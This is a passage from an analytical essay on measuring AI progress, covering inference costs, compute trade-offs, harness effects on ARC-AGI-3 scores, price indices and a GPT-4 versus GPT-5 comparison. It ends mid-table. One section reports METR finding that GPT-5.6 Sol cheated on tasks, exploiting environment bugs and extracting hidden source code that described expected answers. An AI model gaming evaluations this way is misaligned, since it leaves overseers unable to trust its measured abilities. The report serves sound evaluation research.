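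Ord uses almost the same measure in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, dividing the cost of a task at the limit of a model's ability by the hours a human would need. He agrees that if task length and cost both triple, the AI is no less competitive than before. The disagreement is mainly about what has happened.

His evidence comes from a METR chart of time horizon against cost. The last column below converts his hourly figures into Redwood's measure, using his figure of $120 an hour for a human engineer.

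| Model and setting | Cost per human hour of work | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 at its cheapest | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 where its gains level off | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 on 45-minute tasks | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 on 2-hour tasks | $120 | 100% |
| o3 at its cheapest | $40 | 33% |
| o3 on 1.5-hour tasks | $350 | 290% |

Within each model, longer tasks cost far more per hour, so getting the best possible result does involve inference scaling in Redwood's sense. These costs are for tasks that the model fails half the time, so a user who can tell which attempts failed and retries them pays about twice as much per success.

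Ord also finds that models with longer time horizons tend to have higher hourly costs, and takes this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. But a correlation across models doesn't show that costs rose over time, and he hadn't yet plotted them against release dates. In the table, GPT-5, which OpenAI released four months after o3, handles longer tasks at about a third of the hourly cost. Grok 4 is also newer than o3, and its lowest hourly cost is a hundredth of o3's.

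The prices are uncertain. METR apparently estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from the cost of o1, and Ord suspects that these estimates are several times too high. Some curves also jump at the very end, because the model didn't submit its answer until its budget had nearly run out.

### How quickly the cost falls

Both sides of this argument focus on the best models of their time. In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI argues that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls so fast that any burden may be temporary. On FrontierMath, for example, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold, a rate of fivefold per year.

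Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of completing a given task with AI falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, through smaller models, shorter reasoning and better hardware. At that rate, an AI that first completes a task at ten times the human cost would match the human cost after about 12 to 17 months and reach a tenth of it after about two to three years.

This doesn't refute Ord's main claim that practical use will lag behind the best test results until costs come down. A fast decline in costs only shortens the lag, and the lag will still grow if each new model starts out more expensive relative to a human than the last. Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps and that RL helps largely by allowing longer outputs. It also warns that very small models may never become good general agents, and that benchmark results may overstate the abilities of models trained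 to imitate larger ones.

To settle the question, researchers would need to follow one developer's models over several releases, using the same tasks and actual prices. They could then measure the time horizon each model reaches at, say, 5% of human cost. If that horizon doubles as fast as the headline horizon, most progress doesn't depend on spending more relative to a human. If it barely grows while the headline horizon does, Ord is right. A reader of Redwood's essay suggested checking whether costs double faster than horizons, but METR's spending totals can't be used for this check. METR often keeps running a model long after its score has stopped improving, so some totals are many times what the result required.

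METR has since tried something similar with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small network quickly. It estimates an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which human labour becomes more cost-effective than an AI agent. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%.

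All the agents could spend up to $10,000 per run, so a larger allowance doesn't explain the improvement between generations. This gives Redwood's view some support. But the test covers a single optimisation problem that people had already worked on for nearly two years, and even $3,300 is just over 1% of the estimated $250,000 of human effort. The Decoder notes that METR didn't test the newest models or people working together with AI.

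### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

Reasoning at length can make up for some missing training, and the idea is older than the models built for it. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated how much inference compute one would need to save a given amount of training compute in models like GPT-4:

| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Training compute saved |
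|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks with several reasoning steps or separable parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Epoch AI's "Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference" (July 2023) concluded that extra inference compute could let a model match one trained with 100 times as much compute on some tasks, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. The paper considered chain of thought, which OpenAI's o1 used when it was released fourteen months later, but did not estimate how much it could improve performance.

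The exchange also works in the other direction. Villalobos and Atkinson took the scaling law for N parameters and D training tokens, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, and rewrote it in terms of training compute, C = 6ND, and inference compute per token, I = 2N:

L = E + A(I/2)^(-a) + B(C/(3I))^(-b)

Lowering I increases the second term, but a developer can offset that by raising C, as in overtraining. With the constants DeepMind measured, 16 times as much training compute could cut inference compute by about a factor of 5. Beyond that, further cuts in inference compute require disproportionately more training compute.

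How much training compute repeated attempts can save depends mostly on how easily the answers can be checked. If a model solves a programming problem once in a thousand tries, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of including a correct solution, which an automatic test can pick out. When answers are hard to check, someone has to search the thousand attempts for a correct one. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that sampling in this case can reduce training compute only about tenfold, while using 28 times as much inference compute. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model, in which drawing more answers is better than training on more data if the system judges answers well and the task is easy enough. The advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

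The rate also changes with the level of performance. Villalobos and Atkinson tested programs that play the board game Hex, which can search more possible moves instead of having more training. Searching 40 times as much cut the training compute needed by a factor of 10 for weak programs, while searching about 13 times as much cut it by a factor of 40 for strong ones. Near perfect play, training alone could no longer replace search.

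Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, applied the idea to modern reasoning models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the larger group of models needed 111,300 tokens, while models with a tenth of the training compute needed about 1.6 million. He puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these two figures differ by a factor of about 14, which is closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude.

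A smaller model that uses 14 times as many tokens as a larger one uses less than 14 times as much inference compute. If developers scaled parameters and training text in proportion, a model with a tenth of the training compute would have about a third as many parameters and use about a third as much compute per token. It would then need only four or five times as much inference compute. The groups contain models of different ages and designs, so neither the token ratio nor the compute ratio isolates the effect of training compute.

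A cleaner comparison uses OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which were released together. The larger model used nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, its score rose five times as much per additional token as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which tests agents' use of tools, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models benefit more from reasoning on harder tasks. A single exchange rate can't describe these results, because the benefit of a token depends on both the model and the task.

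Extra reasoning tokens don't help on some tasks. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) found that they didn't improve machine translations, which scored about a point lower on an automatic quality measure. No amount of such reasoning could replace better training on that task. In general, Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* estimates that reasoning can substitute for training compute over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns beyond it.

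Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, and that extra tokens eventually stopped helping in every period he studied. He concludes that rules based on training-compute thresholds are still useful, but that regulators should allow for the jump in ability that longer reasoning can bring. The most useful token budget has generally grown over time, so a fixed allowance could soon be too small.

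### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

If reasoning multiplies what a base model can do, it could also hide a slowdown in base models. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February, built a model of METR's time horizons on this idea:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Here h is the time horizon, d is the model's release date, b is base ability and r is the quality of the model's reasoning, which is zero for a model that doesn't reason. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. In the version Ge and colleagues prefer, b and r each follow an S-curve over time. Growth starts exponential, is fastest at the middle of the curve and then levels off. They prove that the product of several such curves, each starting later than the last, can look like continued exponential growth until the final curve levels off.

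They fitted the model to 15 leading AI models up to November 2025. The fit put the midpoint of the base curve in November 2024 and that of the reasoning curve in June 2026. An S-curve is at half its maximum at its midpoint, so in their model better reasoning could at most double the time horizon after June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattened. They present the forecast as a plausible alternative to exponential growth if there is no further breakthrough, and say the data can't rule out either view.

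Little evidence supports the date for the base curve. Every model in the data released after October 2024 was a reasoning model, except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without reasoning. The supposed midpoint of base progress therefore comes just after the last clear observation of a model without reasoning. The statistical model also treats reasoning as either on or off, so it can't separate the effect of better reasoning from that of a larger token budget.

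Results since then have been mostly unfavourable. Ge and colleagues also fitted a single S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025. METR's horizons were around two hours then, so this curve should level off at about four hours. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. This result rules out the single curve and is well above METR's original trend, in which horizons doubled every seven months. It is also well above the two-part model, whose forecast for that spring was nearly the same as the trend's.

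The predicted levelling-off after July is harder to test with the same measure, because METR doesn't evaluate every release and considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Other measures show little sign of a plateau. GPT-6 Astra's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index continued the pace of earlier OpenAI models, and Anthropic's own index rose faster than before. Naam found that OpenAI's horizon on internal research tasks grew slowly between June and October, which is more consistent with the forecast, but the finding covers only four months, and the tasks changed during that time.

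OpenAI's prediction losses are a more direct test of the claim about base models. They changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, as Ge and colleagues would expect if base ability had stalled while reasoning improved, but fell steeply in 2026. OpenAI's base models seem to have stalled temporarily rather than reached a ceiling, and to have improved again once the company invested in larger pretraining runs.

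## Evidence on harnesses, product work and price

Even at a fixed token budget, the same model can get very different scores depending on the software around it. Product work can turn a wrong answer into a right one by adding a calculator, a memory of earlier steps, another try after a failure, or a router that sends hard questions to a stronger model. Faster chips, lower prices and a friendlier tone usually don't make answers better or worse, so they don't belong in an estimate of capability.

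The distinction depends on the limits of the test, though. A system that runs twice as fast can make twice as many attempts in an hour, so speed alone can raise its score if the test has a time limit. Cheaper tokens can have the same effect if the test has a spending limit.

### Tools and prompts as compute-equivalent gains

In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues tried to express this kind of work in units of training compute. They covered tools, prompts, ways of choosing between several answers, fine-tuning data, and scaffolding (programs that organise a model's work, now usually part of the harness).

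"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" uses published results, not new experiments, in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). For example, Toolformer, trained with 1.5e22 FLOP, could use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took 3.1e23 FLOP to train, on tests of facts and mathematics, so its CEG there was above 20. It showed no significant gain in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

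| Enhancement | CEG | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Inference compute per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting for a chain of thought | About 9 on several benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| LATS, a program that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a coding test | None | 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
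| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |

The last column shows that some of these gains came with much more inference. Crediting the gain from LATS to the harness and then adding a separate factor for test-time reasoning may count the same compute twice.

The estimates also depend on which larger models existed. Google trained versions of PaLM with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, and chain-of-thought prompting improved the smaller model's mathematics results more than moving to the larger model did. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) was therefore estimated to be at least about 9, the ratio of the two sizes. This lower bound might have been higher if Google had also trained a version with 2 trillion parameters. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with results from newer models, the gains were smaller.

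A CEG also isn't meaningful when the model can't do the task at all without the enhancement. For example, one program let GPT-4 plan chemical syntheses and control the laboratory equipment that carried them out. No amount of extra pretraining would let a language model control that equipment on its own, so Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many of the agent programs they reviewed. Modern harnesses mostly enable tasks like this, which the model couldn't do without them.

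The best-known later measurement of this kind is Epoch AI's CEG for reasoning models, which depends on the token budget. No one seems to have published a CEG for a complete modern harness. The best recent evidence compares one model's scores in two harnesses, but the difference can't be converted into training compute.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a system has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people, so it isn't simply the share of games solved. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports headline scores for Astra of 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness, both published on the same day in September 2026.

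The harnesses differ in what the model keeps between moves. In the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by replacing older material with a condensed version (compaction).

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, "max" and "high". The full results allow a comparison at the same setting:

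| Reasoning effort | Score with Standard | Score with Provider Adapter | Cost with Standard | Cost with Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |

Astra scores higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness, by 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. With the Provider Adapter, it scores almost as well with reasoning turned off as with it turned on, so how much reasoning helps on this test depends heavily on the harness. The Standard harness also cost more at every setting. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

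OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the explanation.

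ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models because every developer's model gets the same minimal interface. It also thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

Using the same interface puts some models at a greater disadvantage than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so the Standard harness takes away something they have learned to rely on. A model trained to write good notes would lose less. The Standard score therefore compares models fairly under one set of conditions, but may be a poor estimate of what each could do at its best.

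Mixing the two harnesses distorts the comparison much more than using either one for both models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the Standard harness, which looks like an improvement of 92 points. The improvement is 55 points with the Standard harness for both models, and about 60 with OpenAI's context management for both. The second figure is rougher because Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games, which seem to be easier.

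ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. For one maze game, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting the guards' movements. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

A harness feature's effect on cost can also vary. Compaction was part of the cheaper setup on ARC-AGI-3, but *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that it raised the cost per task for agents that work with data by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8, depending on the group of models. Dividing the work among several agents raised the cost by a factor of 1.7 in one group and 4 in another. Even in the basic setup, a task cost $8.46 with Astra and about five cents with the cheapest model mentioned, a GLM model.

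### The scoring rule

How evaluators define success can matter as much as the harness. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

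| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same attempts by the same model. On METR's original trend, in which horizons doubled every seven months, an increase that large would take more than two and a half years.

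Each rule has a problem. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the horizon too short. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. Based on the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI shared, it thinks Sol's software and research abilities are not far beyond those of other leading models. This makes 270 hours hard to believe, but doesn't show how far the true figure is from 11 hours.

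Cheating rates differ between models, which complicates comparisons across years. The choice of rule makes no difference to an older model that never cheats, so it changes the ratio between the two models by the full factor of 24. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If so, part of the difference would again come from the harness.

### Giving an old model a fair test

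Rerunning a test with GPT-4 in a modern harness, to remove the effect of the harness, can easily make GPT-4 look worse than it was. OpenAI didn't train the original GPT-4 to keep private reasoning across a long series of tool calls or to continue from a compacted history. Its standard version could read only about 8,000 tokens at a time. The history in the ARC-AGI-3 harness can reach 175,000 characters, most of it game grids, which OpenAI's tokenizer splits into about one token per character. GPT-4 would therefore read less than a twentieth of what a new model can use.

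Formatting errors cause a similar problem. A harness may reject a tool request because of a misplaced bracket. If GPT-4 chooses the right file to open but formats the request incorrectly, the test records a programming failure.

Still, old models can use new software. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 with the LATS program around it beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a coding test. LATS required no extra training but used about 80 times as much inference compute.

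A fair test would give the old model time to learn the new harness. The developer or evaluator would first adapt the prompts, tool formats and memory to what the old model can handle, and then fine-tune it briefly on successful examples of tool use. The results from 2023 suggest that this need not take much compute. The fine-tuning for Toolformer took about 0.1% of the model's training compute, and teaching a version of GPT-3 to use a web browser took about 0.01%. The evaluator would also run the new model in the old harness and use the same scoring rule and limits on spending throughout. These invented scores show why all the combinations matter:

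| | 2023 harness | 2026 harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 15% |
| Old model after brief training in the new harness | Not needed | 35% |
| New model | 40% | 70% |

With both models in the new harness, the new model appears to be 55 points better than the old one. The gap falls to 35 points after the old model is briefly trained, and it is only 20 points in the old harness. The last two gaps differ by 15 points because the new model benefits more from the new harness. Those 15 points depend on both the model and the harness, so assigning them to either one is arbitrary.

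The amount of training needs a limit, since enough reinforcement learning would produce a new model. A limit of 0.1% of GPT-4's estimated training compute would allow 2e22 FLOP, which is more than it took to train Toolformer from scratch and probably enough to teach a format. It is also well below the 3.75% that DeepSeek used to turn a base model into the reasoning model R1-Zero.

Outsiders can't run this test on GPT-4, because only OpenAI can retrain the original model freely. They could run it on 2023 models with published weights, such as Llama 2, to find out how much a modern harness usually understates an old model's abilities. Without such a correction, a low score for GPT-4 in a modern agent harness is weak evidence about its abilities.

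### The price of a fixed score

Price is an attractive measure because it covers everything the user pays for, including a large model, long reasoning, repeated attempts and a wasteful harness. It also doesn't require knowing how the developer trained the model.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues also ran their regression the other way round, to estimate how fast the cost of a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on the benchmark by the lowest token prices available at the time and fitted:

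log(price) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂t

With t in years, a β₂ of −1.67 means that the price of a fixed score falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The main estimates exclude any model if an earlier one had both a better score and a lower cost.

Gundlach and colleagues then tried to isolate the contribution of better methods. Any company can host an open-weight model, one whose parameters are published, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The researchers therefore repeated the estimate with only these models and divided the result by the yearly improvement in hardware, a factor of about 1.4.

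| Yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond (science) | OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× (2.4 to 11.5) | 11.7× (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Open-weight models | 4.6× (2.2 to 9.6) | 4.7× (1.9 to 11.3) |
| Open-weight models, hardware removed | 3.2× (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3× (1.4 to 7.9) |

On SWE-bench Verified, the central estimate for all models was 4.7×, but the interval ran from 0.7× to 32×, which includes no progress (1×).

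Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference between all models and open-weight ones to shrinking profit margins. Margins would then account for a factor of about 1.2 in science and 2.5 in mathematics. But a company charges the same price per token for both subjects, so margins can hardly explain the whole gap between those two factors. Closed models' efficiency at mathematics may have improved faster than that of open ones.

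How fast the price falls also depends on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. A single rate is therefore a poor way to estimate what GPT-4's abilities should cost today.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the 3.2× figure to measure progress in inference efficiency and notes that it is close to the rate for pretraining. This agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because better pretraining alone would not make the two rates match. In a balanced model, the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute. If better pretraining methods cut the training compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three and changed nothing else, compute per token would fall by a factor of only about 1.7. The rest of a 3.2-fold saving would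 have to come from elsewhere, such as overtraining, sparse designs or shorter reasoning.

The best available score became more expensive even as the price of a fixed score fell. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the leading model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. At their rates, if last year's best score cost $100, the same score would cost $10 to $20 this year, but this year's best score would cost $300 to $1,800.

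### Price per token and price per task

Estimates based on token prices often show a much faster fall. Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that matched GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model cost $0.12 and scored higher. Epoch AI's fitted trend was a 40-fold fall in price per year. For other benchmarks and levels of performance, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. Epoch AI warns that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

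The price of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and one can rise while the other falls. If a new model charges a fifth as much per token but writes ten times as many tokens, each answer costs twice as much. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their estimates are lower than Epoch AI's. They also used more models and left out 2023, when prices may have been falling unusually fast.

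With agents, the price of a token is hard to define because developers charge different rates for fresh input, input stored from an earlier step (cached input) and output. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down the costs of coding tasks at the list prices of Moonshot's Kimi K3. At low reasoning effort, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the bill. Output made up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the bill, so an output token cost about 50 times as much as a cached one.

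Suppose a new harness makes the agent reread twice as much of its stored history and changes nothing else. The task then uses 90% more tokens and costs 27% more, so the average price per token falls by a third even though the task is more expensive.

### What a price index can show

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, took the approach that statistical agencies use for products that improve quickly, such as computers. The simplest kind of index follows the price of each existing model from month to month. It misses most of the improvement, because developers rarely cut the price of an old model and instead release a better one at a similar price. Zhu therefore estimated each model's capability from many benchmarks and fitted:

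log(price) = α + β × capability + δ_t

The term δ_t has a separate value for each month and measures how price changes at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the quality-adjusted list price per token fell by about 40% a year (interval 10% to 59%). The prices of existing models fell by only 7% a year. The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole decline came from models getting better.

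A fall of 40% a year is a factor of about 1.7, far below the other estimates:

| Source | What the estimate follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest token price at GPT-4's level in science | 40× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given science or mathematics score | 5× to 12× |
| Zhu | List price per token at a given capability, averaged over the market | 1.7× |

Zhu also cites a 2026 estimate by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI that the lowest cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13× a year since 2023. These results needn't contradict each other. Emberson and Roodman's estimate and Epoch AI's token-price trend both follow the cheapest option at each moment, and most models cost more than that for the same performance. The results also cover different periods, which matters because two months in 2025 account for half of the total change in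 Zhu's index, and prices in it show no clear fall from January to July 2026.

Zhu's rate depends strongly on how the index measures capability. Removing six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data left the order of the models almost unchanged but reduced the yearly fall from 40% to 29%. Other ways of handling errors in the capability scores gave falls of up to 59%. The index depends on the size of the capability gaps between models, which is much less certain than their order.

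The paper makes no firm claim about the price per completed task. An earlier version from August 2026 reported a result, but Zhu withdrew it in November. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to all earlier months. Two versions of the index rose and one fell, and every interval was consistent with no change. Tasks may still have become cheaper. The data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Emberson and Roodman's estimate, so they can't be used to test it.

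### What distorts prices

A list price includes the seller's profit, so it can fall sharply while the cost of running the model barely changes. If a developer charges $10 with a margin of 80%, its cost is $2. If competition later forces it to charge $2 with a margin of 20%, its cost is $1.60. The price has fallen fivefold, but the developer's efficiency has improved by only 25%.

Subsidies, by contrast, lower prices, because a company may sell below cost to win customers. Gundlach and colleagues excluded models with a listed price of zero, which they believe were mostly promotional offers, but a subsidized price above zero is harder to spot. When a company withdraws a subsidy, its model can look less efficient even though the model hasn't changed.

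Many customers don't pay the list price. Zhu mentions discounts for stored prompts, for work that can wait and for large contracts, most of which are confidential. Actual prices fell faster than the index if these discounts grew, and more slowly if they shrank. One model in Zhu's data had three different prices on its release day, depending on where a customer bought it.

Cheaper hardware can lower prices even when the model stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues correct for this effect using an average trend of about 30% a year, but a developer with its own chips or a favourable contract may have seen a very different trend. A token price also does not show how much compute was used to train the model or a larger one it learned from.

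## How to adjust a comparison across years

Estimates of GPT-5's effective compute range from 1.5 to several hundred times GPT-4's, depending on the method. Part of that spread is measurement error, but much of it comes from comparing different things. The procedure below is meant to separate those comparisons.

### Name the question and list the compute

The first step is to write down the question, because the measurements that matter depend on it. Comparing base models can show whether OpenAI got better at pretraining. Finished models and catch-up progress are more useful for estimating how soon a rival could match GPT-5. A customer choosing between two models needs scores and prices, and hardly needs to know their training compute.

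The next step is to list compute separately for pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL), synthetic data and inference per task. Readers can't recover these figures from a published total, and they need them because a FLOP of RL doesn't improve a model by the same amount as a FLOP of pretraining, and because inference uses compute again for every answer.

The RL entry should be split into parts. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides it into generating attempts, updating the model and scoring the attempts. Scoring takes almost no compute when a fixed rule checks the answers, but can take a lot when another model does. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also counts a pass through a reference model, a fixed copy used to keep the trained model from changing too much. This pass adds about 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the 8 for generating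 and training. For a model with 100 billion active parameters that generates 5 trillion tokens during RL, the total rises from 4e24 to 5e24 FLOP.

A chart in *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, compares models using compute totals that cover different parts of training. The total for Limite 1B includes pretraining, distillation and fine-tuning but not RL. The total for VibeThinker 3B includes only one training stage, and the total for MiniCPM5 2B includes one trillion tokens from the middle of training but not the earlier pretraining. The scores also come from several sources with different test setups. The report discloses all of this in an appendix, but someone who looks only at the chart could easily mistake a missing training stage for greater efficiency.

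### Make the measurements comparable

Researchers can compare base models by their prediction loss on the same held-out text. Converting the loss to bits per byte keeps a new tokenizer from looking like a change in ability. Using several kinds of text also helps, since the model that predicts code better may predict mathematics worse.

A comparison of finished systems should plot score against inference cost, because a single score reflects only one budget. Suppose an older model scores 50% on a test at $8 per task and never exceeds 55% at any budget. A newer model scores 50% at $1 and 70% at $8. The newer model costs one-eighth as much at a score of 50%, and scores 20 points higher at $8. The cost ratio at 70% is undefined, because the older model can't reach that score.

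Evaluators should run both models in the same harness with the same scoring rule, ideally after briefly training the older model in that harness. Otherwise, the comparison partly measures the software around the models. Changing only the harness moved GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 36 to 80 points.

Any report of an efficiency factor should also state the reference method, the scale and the level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated how fast the compute needed to train image classifiers fell. That compute halved every 7.7 months at an accuracy of 60% and every 0.67 months at 88%, more than ten times as fast. The 88% figure is probably unreliable, since only the newest models came close to that level, but a rate reported without the accuracy still leaves out most of the information.

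Multiplying published gains for individual improvements overstates their combined effect, because the gains overlap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the separate gains multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain is a factor of 7.9.

The last step is to rerun the whole calculation with different plausible inputs and report the range of results. Errors in yearly rates compound, so the interval for progress in pretraining methods, 1.8 to 6.3 times a year, becomes 4 to 83 times over the 2.4 years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

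### Why shares of credit depend on the order

People often want to know how much of an improvement came from the base model and how much from reasoning. If each makes the other more useful, the answer depends on which one they count first. These scores are invented:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 10 | 20 |
| New base model | 20 | 60 |

Upgrading the base model alone adds 10 points, and so does adding reasoning alone. Making both changes adds 50 points, so 30 of them appear only when the two are combined. If the developer makes the changes one at a time, whichever comes second adds 40 points, and neither order gives a wrong account.

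The usual remedy is to average each change's contribution over every possible order, which gives its Shapley value. The base model and reasoning each get (10 + 40)/2 = 25 points. Erdil and Besiroglu used this method to divide the credit for progress from AlexNet to ViT-e, a much later image classifier. They attributed about 42% to better algorithms, 44% to more compute and 15% to more data.

Averaging over all orders gives a consistent way to divide the gain among the inputs. The shares add up to the whole gain, two inputs that contribute equally get equal shares, and nobody can change the result by choosing a convenient order.

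But a developer in the example would gain 10 points from the new base model if it didn't have reasoning, and 40 if it already did, so the 25-point average isn't the base model's true share. Whichever of those two figures applies to the developer is the useful one for deciding what to work on next.

The shares also depend on how finely you divide the inputs. Suppose reasoning consists of RL training and a large token budget, and neither has an effect without the other. Counting them separately leaves the scores in the table unchanged but gives three inputs and six possible orders. The base model's share then falls from 25 to 20 points, while RL and the token budget get 15 each.

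The share of progress credited to better methods also depends on whether the comparison divides up growth in effective compute or improvement in perplexity. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a rough estimate that effective compute grew 22-billion-fold between 2014 and 2023, through a 22,000-fold gain from better methods and a millionfold increase in physical compute. On a logarithmic scale, methods account for about 42% of that growth. The researchers also used Shapley values to divide the improvement in predicted perplexity. This credited methods with about 19% of the progress from a 2012 network to GPT-3, and 7% of the progress from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. The different periods explain some of the gap between these shares and the 42%.

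Outsiders can't do this calculation properly for GPT-4 and GPT-5, because it requires scores for GPT-4's base model with GPT-5's RL and for GPT-5's base model without that RL.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5 as an example

This illustrative comparison uses outside estimates that GPT-5's training compute was about 2.5 times GPT-4's. If GPT-5's total was 5e25 FLOP, pretraining used between 1.7e25 and 4.5e25 FLOP, or 0.8 to 2.1 times what GPT-4 used, and RL used the rest. The entry for synthetic data stays blank.

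The simplest way to include better methods is to multiply the 2.5 by a yearly rate of progress, compounded over 2.4 years. If methods improve 3-fold a year, the multiplier is 3^2.4, or about 14, which gives 35 times GPT-4's effective compute. If they improve 6-fold a year, the multiplier is about 74, which gives 185 times.

| Method | GPT-5 relative to GPT-4 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
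| Training compute alone | About 2.5× | Pretraining and RL, with no allowance for better methods |
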